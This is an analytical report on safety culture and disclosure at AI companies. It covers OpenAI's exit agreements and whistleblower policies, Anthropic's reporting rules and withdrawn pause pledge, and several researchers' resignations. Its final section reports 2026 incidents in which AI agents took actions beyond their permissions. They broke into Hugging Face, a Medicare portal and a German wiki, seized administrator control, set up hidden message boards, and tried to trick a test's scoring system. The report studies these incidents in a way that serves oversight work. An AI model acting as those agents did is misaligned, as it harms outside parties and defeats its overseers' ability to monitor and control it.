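### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led Superalignment, a team OpenAI had set up the year before to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. On 17 May Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman replied that he was sad to see Leike leave and that the company had more to do.

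Leike also wrote that the Superalignment team had been "struggling for compute", a claim that someone with access could check. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, but Fortune later reported that the team never got that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after its leaders left.

Computing power is OpenAI's main expense, so its failure to provide the computing power it promised is strong evidence of its leaders' priorities. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than the evidence, since a company can give one team too few resources and still do safety work elsewhere.

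### How the exit agreement worked

On the day of Leike's post, Vox revealed the terms that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The terms worked because employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity, which becomes theirs, or "vests", over time. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so staff who want to sell must wait for a tender offer, when the company allows sales. OpenAI could therefore threaten to cancel departing employees' equity or to stop them from selling it.

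Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents, from which it is possible to reconstruct the steps:

1. OpenAI sent the departing employee termination papers. Its rules allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed the papers expired after seven.
2. By signing, the employee gave up legal claims against OpenAI and agreed never to criticise it, for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it.
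3. In return, the employee kept equity that had already vested. OpenAI offered nothing new.
4. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".
5. When another refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers.

The last threat meant that a person who refused to sign might never be able to sell their equity, even though OpenAI could truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

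A court might not have upheld these terms. The US National Labor Relations Board had severely restricted such clauses in severance agreements the year before, though not for supervisors, according to IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024). But someone with a week to decide and perhaps millions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to sign without knowing whether the terms are enforceable.

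Most of the former employees whose cases Vox described signed the exit agreements. The Decoder reported that one of them, Jacob Hilton, wrote that he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on preparing for advanced AI, refused and told Vox about the clauses. However, in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee who had moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recalled signing without ever thinking that OpenAI might take back their equity. They had assumed that no company would sue someone for a true and reasonable criticism.

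### Why silence was uninformative

When former employees are free to speak, their silence is mild evidence that they have nothing alarming to report. As an invented example, suppose half of the people leaving a company have serious safety concerns, and 60% of those would say so publicly. Out of 100 people leaving, 30 would speak and 70 would stay silent, and 20 of the silent ones would have serious concerns. An outsider who heard nothing from one of them could lower their estimate of the chance that this person had serious concerns from 50% to about 29%.

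If an exit agreement left only 5% of the worried people willing to speak, two or three of the 100 would speak and about 97 would stay silent, of whom 47 or 48 would have concerns. A person's silence would then lower the chance that they have concerns from 50% to only 49%, so it would be almost worthless as evidence.

The secrecy clause made this worse, because an outsider who didn't know about the agreement would still have thought the chance was 29% and been reassured by a silence that the company had obtained by threatening people's equity. Because the agreement banned criticism but not praise, former staff's public comments would also have been more favourable than their real opinions.

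### What Altman knew, and what OpenAI withdrew

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. He said OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and would not do so. He also said he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then published more documents. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day rule, and on 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that manages staff equity. Those papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero at its discretion, and to choose who could take part in tender offers. OpenAI didn't answer when Vox asked how this fitted with Altman's statement. Altman may not have read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents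 prepared by lawyers. But even by his own account, OpenAI had been silencing its former staff for years without his noticing.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism. It also removed the ban from its standard exit papers. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI did not release former employees from mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees.

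Outsiders still had no list of who was free to speak. As *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out at the time, anyone OpenAI had not released would be unable to say so. The best available remedy was for former staff to say publicly that they were free to criticise the company. Someone still bound can't honestly say that, so a former employee's silence is a warning, although it may also reflect indifference.

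### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024 a group of thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable. They asked companies to do four things:

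- stop using contracts or threats to financial benefits to prevent criticism about risk
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, said that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence first, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The letter asked for better procedures but disclosed no particular danger, so outsiders had nothing specific to verify. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important.

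In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies to impede such reports. This accusation was more serious than the one about public criticism, because regulators rely mainly on staff to learn about problems that only insiders can see. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit papers.

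### The Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI published that policy in October 2024. Staff could already report anonymously through its Integrity Line, which began that April according to OpenAI (2026). The company therefore had a hotline while it was still telling departing employees that they might lose their equity.

The first version, from OpenAI (2024), was three pages long. In it, OpenAI promised not to retaliate against people who raised concerns in good faith, but it treated AI safety concerns mainly as reports of broken rules. If an employee was worried about a launch that broke no law or policy, OpenAI would refer the concern to the team responsible for the subject, which might be the team that wanted to launch.

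OpenAI replaced it on 12 January 2026 with a longer policy that gives safety concerns their own category (OpenAI, 2026). The new policy covers employees, contractors and others who provide services to the company, and handles the two kinds of report quite differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy | A good-faith concern that a product or model could cause harm |
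| Where to raise it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the Integrity Line, among others | Preferably in ordinary discussion, but Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| Timing | OpenAI aims to acknowledge it in two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days | No stated deadline |
| What happens | An investigator gathers evidence and determines whether someone broke a rule | Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are deciding with enough information |

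OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. This is defensible, because researchers often disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and an investigator looking for a culprit is unlikely to settle the question. But the review mainly tests how a decision was made. If the right executives had the right information and chose to launch anyway, Compliance could close the case without anyone deciding whether the employee was correct. Compliance can also escalate the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, an option the 2024 policy didn't offer for safety concerns.

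The policy also invites staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The advice is sensible, but the experience of Commonwealth Bank, where good intent became an excuse for poor results, suggests that managers could misuse it.

Staff may report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, but the policy lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, and confidentiality agreements still cover trade secrets. OpenAI has therefore met the first of the letter's requests almost entirely. It has met the second only in part, because its own Compliance team runs the anonymous line. It has not accepted the fourth, beyond the limited protection that some laws give.

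In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of its kind from a frontier AI company. But AIWI found no way to appeal, no clear guarantee that Compliance is independent of executives, and no commitment to report on how the system performs, so outsiders can judge only what the company has promised.

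### Why reasons for leaving are hard to verify

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy team, in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report the following month. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She said the allegation was false, and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

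Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. OpenAI's policy would forbid her dismissal if the company was punishing her for her objections, but allow it if she had discriminated against a colleague. Settling the question requires evidence about her conduct and her managers' motives. A court could compel both sides to produce that evidence, but employers rarely publish personnel files, and a former employee may not have the documents to prove her case.

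Zoë Hitzig's reasons for leaving OpenAI are easier to examine. Hitzig, a researcher, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay in February 2026, Scripps News reported. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, where users had left an "archive of human candor" about their health, relationships and careers. She argued that advertising would give OpenAI an incentive to keep people engaged and to influence them in ways nobody yet understands. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News.

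An outsider can assess this argument without trusting Hitzig, because it concerns a business model that anyone can observe. She said only that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be underway". Her resignation shows she thought the matter serious enough to leave over, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats staff who raise concerns internally.

People also leave for several reasons at once. A researcher may be worried about safety, tired, and tempted by a competitor's offer, and will probably mention whichever reason sounds best.

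### How many departures are too many?

An outsider needs to know how many people would have left anyway before treating departures as a warning. That number is the size of the safety staff multiplied by the rate at which comparable employees leave. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and 15% of its other researchers leave each year. Seven or eight safety researchers would then leave in an ordinary year, and ten or more would leave by chance in about one year out of five. The probability of seeing at least that many departures by chance falls below 5% only when the number reaches 13.

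Even this calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to leave, and often they don't. Colleagues may follow a leader who resigns, or may leave because the company has dissolved their team. Several of the May 2024 departures may have shared a cause, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of unconnected resignations.

Outsiders calculating a departure rate seldom know the size of the team or the rate to compare it with. At OpenAI, they would also have to decide whether reassigned people still count as safety staff. The company dissolved its Superalignment team and moved some of the members to other teams. It did the same with the group that advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024.

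News outlets also give more coverage to people who leave with a public statement. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness in the same month that Hitzig resigned, but a count of departures would leave him out. The comparison should include arrivals and cover rival companies over the same period, because competition for staff can raise turnover at all of them without any change in risk culture.

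A departure is more informative when the person gives up something to speak and makes a claim that others can check. Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement, which made his account more credible than an ordinary complaint. But the documents settled the matter. Vox could publish the termination letters and signature pages, and Altman confirmed within a day that the equity provision existed.

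## Anthropic: a published reporting policy and a withdrawn pause pledge

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published rules for how staff can report suspected violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it rewrote that framework and withdrew a promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or release models without adequate safeguards. The reporting rules affect whether staff can speak up, and the rewrite is evidence of tone from the top because it concerns what leaders do when they doubt they can keep a safety promise.

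### Non-disparagement agreements

Anthropic, like OpenAI, asked departing staff not to criticise it. In July 2024, two months after Vox revealed OpenAI's terms, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied these clauses to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

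A commenter replied to McCandlish that this seemed to be "a straightforward lie", because the agreements the commenter had seen plainly forbade people from mentioning the clause. In a follow-up collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish said Anthropic was not claiming that it had never offered confidential agreements. He repeated that anyone who had signed one could now say so.

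Anthropic's terms put less pressure on people than OpenAI's did, because nobody risked losing equity they had already earned. But their secrecy made former employees' silence misleading in the same way.

Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. The company can still offer clauses that forbid other criticism. A former employee who believes an executive misled the board may not know whether that counts as a safety concern.

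### How the reporting policy works

Anthropic gave staff a revised policy on noncompliance reporting and protection from retaliation in February 2026 and published it on 24 March, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026). The revision added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might breach the framework.

Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members. When Anthropic first published it, AIWI, the non-profit that later reviewed OpenAI's policy, found that it also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate models.

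Reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the framework and approves decisions about models. Staff can instead choose at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The framework has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, although he and the officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

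Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, the hotline provider whose data Stubben and Welch studied. One employee has said that people can reach the platform from a private device, even after leaving the company, and receive a random password for logging back in. They can then exchange messages with the company without giving their name. This could avoid a problem found at Boeing, where people who filed reports did not always learn the outcome. The system gives less protection to someone who reports a fact that only a few colleagues know, because others could guess who reported it.

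Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, record its findings and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

This policy covers only suspected breaches of the framework. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published, so, as AIWI pointed out, this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. It doesn't cover an employee's concern that a launch is dangerous but within the rules. OpenAI's January 2026 policy has a separate category for such concerns.

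This limit became more important when Anthropic rewrote the framework. Many of its safety plans are now public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Missing one is not necessarily a breach, which makes a channel for reporting breaches less useful.

Anthropic has not committed to publishing how many reports it receives from staff or what happened to them. Its Risk Reports, which it must issue every three to six months, have to cover many topics, but staff reports are not among them. The framework also provides for an outside review about once a year, which checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

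Anthropic has disclosed some failures that it discovered internally. In October 2024 it said it had finished one round of safety evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. This change may have been sensible, but it also relaxed a deadline that Anthropic had missed.

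### The promise to hold models back

The original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model showed a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The company's changelog describes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

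The promise was less absolute than that wording suggests. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed level 3 safeguards before they were ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until they were. Anthropic had also left level 4 and above largely undefined.

The framework changed what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026) says that it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet the framework's level 3, and that it activated level 3 in May 2025 at reasonable cost.

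But Anthropic also loosened some requirements shortly before they applied. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had promised in 2023 to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, but had not done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text, and later said it had defined the abilities that would require level 4. The original promise had also included detailed tests for warning signs. Shortly before the release, Anthropic also changed its policy so that level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the relevant risks.

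Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, made any duty to delay depend on competitors. The current version has these rules:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon match it | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
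| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others but is not in Anthropic's own table. It describes the situation in which competitive pressure would be greatest.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady pace would not count as doubling, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company still promises to keep protections at least as strong as level 3 for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

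In April, Anthropic clarified that it may pause in other circumstances too, and would "strongly consider" doing so. This leaves it free to pause, but gives outsiders no basis for saying that it should have paused and didn't.

### Candour or retreat

Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the one that stopped will be less able to do safety research or influence anyone. It adds that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, that the US government has shown little interest in safety rules, and that a company may be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. For example, RAND researchers concluded that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this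 would defeat their purpose.

These are serious reasons, and the company published them along with an account of what had not worked. But every developer could make the argument about competitors, and if they all did, nobody would ever pause. Anthropic's own history also weakens that argument somewhat. The company credits its first framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, so one company's promise did influence others. Adopting a framework is a much smaller step than halting a model, though, and competitors might not have copied a halt. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers carry on, "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before having to choose between pausing and keeping up with competitors.

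The less charitable reading is that Anthropic is gradually loosening its standards under competitive pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The company says it changed the wording to track the threat more accurately.

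Some changes went the other way. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, although The Next Web noted that the trust had not yet used it. The blogger Zvi, often a critic of the company, was at first sceptical of the reports, but he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August one had changed his mind because it revealed alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

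Both readings are partly right. Anthropic was open about the rewrite, but the new standard is lower. It was less open about removing its promise to define level 4, which it explained in a marked-up copy of the policy but did not flag in the main version history.

Internal records could show which motive mattered more. If managers proposed the change after learning that a particular model would not meet its safeguard requirements, or that a delay would lose customers, competition probably drove it. If safety staff had already argued for a year that the thresholds were unworkable, Anthropic's account is more convincing. Outsiders rarely see such records without a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

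Future Risk Reports may provide some public evidence. When Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must explain the comparison in the report, so readers could see how often it relies on that argument. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic holding back a finished, profitable model while a less careful competitor released its own.

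### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, two weeks before the company published version 3.0. NDTV reported that he warned that the world was in peril from AI and from a "whole series of interconnected crises". Commentators suggested that he resigned because of compromises on safety.

The letter only weakly supports that theory. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) observed that Sharma lamented the state of things but accused nobody. Someone leaving a careful company could have written much the same letter as someone leaving a careless one. Sharma may have known that the framework was about to change, but the dates alone can't show that this influenced him. The day after he resigned, Anthropic published a report on whether one of its models might sabotage its work, which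 made it easier for readers to see separate events as connected.

The attention a resignation gets is also a poor guide to how much it reveals. Sharma's letter drew roughly a million views in 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026), compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI and more than 100 million for the post by Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September. Sharma's letter made no claim that outsiders could check as easily as Leike's complaint about computing power.

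### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's releases

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He was worried about AI speeding up its own development and about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators.

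Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people dismissed the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share offering, while others thought it asked for far too little. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, gives most of the dates needed to compare the essay with what the company did.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model |
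| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | It files a prospectus that mentions a delay in training |
| 9 November | It releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Its shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes a second essay and describes the delay |

Anthropic released three models in the two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, which shows that his call had not yet led the company to give up sales. The releases don't prove that he was insincere, because developers take months to build such models and Opus 5.5 must have been nearly finished when the essay appeared.

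The delay in training is better evidence. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. Employees can see whether their colleagues have changed jobs, so this claim would be hard to fake internally.

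Tech Trenches correctly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. But the blog also gives the best reason to believe in the delay: Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had postponed training by more than a month, and false statements there carry legal risk. Outsiders still can't tell whether the November plan was firm or whether training would have started late anyway.

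They also cannot infer the cost of the delay from the share price. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Holding back Mythos may have been a bigger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but if it is right, Anthropic accepted a delay that hurt its competitive position in the months just after it had withdrawn its promise to make such delays, which is hard to explain if competition alone decides what it does.

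Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research may continue, and the company decides what qualifies. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out. The 2023 framework at least named test results that would force a decision. Amodei himself writes, in a passage quoted by Zvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

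## Five companies' disclosure of AI agent incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers, reached outside companies' and other parties' computer systems without permission during training or testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged such incidents. A fifth company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the victim in the best-documented case. When a company finds that its agent has broken into someone else's system, its managers must decide whom to tell and how soon, sometimes knowing that the victim hasn't noticed. Unlike a published policy, the dates of those decisions show how the company behaved.

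### What happened and who spoke first

In spring a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

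Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta commented on its own case on 5 August. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed events from May.

| Case | Event | Company learned of it | Told those affected | Public disclosure | Who spoke first |
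|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July* | 20 July | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August* | 10 September | By 24 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Spring | — | — | Early September | Reuters |
| Anthropic | From April* | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | — | — | — | 5 August | — |
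| Google | May | — | — | September | The press |

\* The date comes only from the company. A dash means there is no firm date.

Another party made each of OpenAI's three incidents public before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced the breach of its systems without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The Australian government revealed the Medicare breach (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on 5 September, after Reuters had published its own investigation (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

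Only the first two cases have enough dates to separate the stages of the delay.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to OpenAI learning of it | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| From learning of it to telling those affected | Same day | At least 29 days |
| From telling those affected to public disclosure | 1 day | About 14 days |
| Total | 10 days | About 97 days |

For Anthropic, the time from the earliest event to publication was three to four months, and for Google it was three to five.

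Outsiders can check some of these dates better than others. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and outside researchers who read the agents' records agree. Two parties know when OpenAI gave notice, so either could contradict a false date. The most important date for judging a company's candour is when its staff first learned of an incident, but only the company knows that date.

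### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. It describes three times when staff saw signs of trouble before the break-in.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using shared software as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders investigating an outage discovered that agents had taken administrator control of that software. They took the software offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the known weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

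According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But OpenAI also says that one team had seen such activity about six weeks earlier, and responders had seen it eight days earlier. Campos and colleagues blame this kind of failure on managers who hold back bad news. Here, the cause may instead have been that the May team did not know its observation mattered to the people who respond to security alerts. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

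Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". This is a fair defence of the May team, which saw one agent misbehave, but a weaker defence of the decision to resume testing on 7 July, because responders knew by then that agents had seized control of a company system.

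The technical report does not reveal whether anyone objected to continuing on 27 June or to resuming in July. It also does not give the date when the board's safety committee first heard of these warnings. Outsiders can therefore learn that information failed to reach the right people, but not whether staff were afraid to pass it on.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for severe alerts and now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, those teams needed a reason to stop a test. The new rule is an improvement if staff follow it, and OpenAI could show that they do by publishing how many severe alerts it receives and how many lead to a pause.

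OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved that monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the claim is less reassuring about future incidents, which may look different.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited in researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI, which invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

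The reviewers had generous access to the agents but little opportunity to study the organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded from the review the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI also set the review period to begin on 26 June because agents first gained administrator control then, although the internal team had first seen trouble a month earlier. In practice, nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later, after all three warnings.

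Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. The researchers may have learned this only after the incident, so their account does not show how many people knew before it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a broad description of the terms. The reviewers said they had noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They stood by their substantive findings, but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting decisions. This admission is unusually frank, and any reviewer who depends on an invitation faces the same problem.

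OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. This difference suggests that the reviewers judged the evidence independently.

But they had to rely on AI for much of the analysis, since the records were far too long to read. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. They found many errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

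The expert panel that studied Boeing's safety culture could ask whether employees trusted the reporting system, but no outsider has had the chance to ask this at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations that would examine whether a company's fixes address the causes, which it acknowledges could take weeks or months.

### Why Australia waited a month

Documents that a minister tabled in Australia's parliament give the fullest public account of how OpenAI notified a victim. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs.

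Agency staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it, so the government's own delay accounted for most of the two weeks between notice and publication. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had reason to complain that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

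Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical contacts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

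Wanting more facts was reasonable, but it doesn't justify a month's silence towards the victim. The weakness in the portal was still there when Services Australia tested it in mid-September, so someone else could have used it while OpenAI was gathering facts. OpenAI had also shown that it could move faster when it told a supplier about a flaw in the supplier's software on 6 July, the day after its responders found it. OpenAI used that software and needed the supplier to fix it, but it didn't need a fix from Medicare.

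A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI may have told Hugging Face much sooner than Services Australia because it expected only Hugging Face to find out on its own. Hugging Face was already investigating, had gone to the police, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its records. It might soon have identified OpenAI without any help, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing.

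The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The attack on Hugging Face was days old and involved stolen credentials, so it was more urgent than a breach from June. OpenAI did eventually email Services Australia about that breach, which a company set on concealment would not have done. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered it otherwise. Slow and badly organised notification explains the Medicare case better than concealment does.

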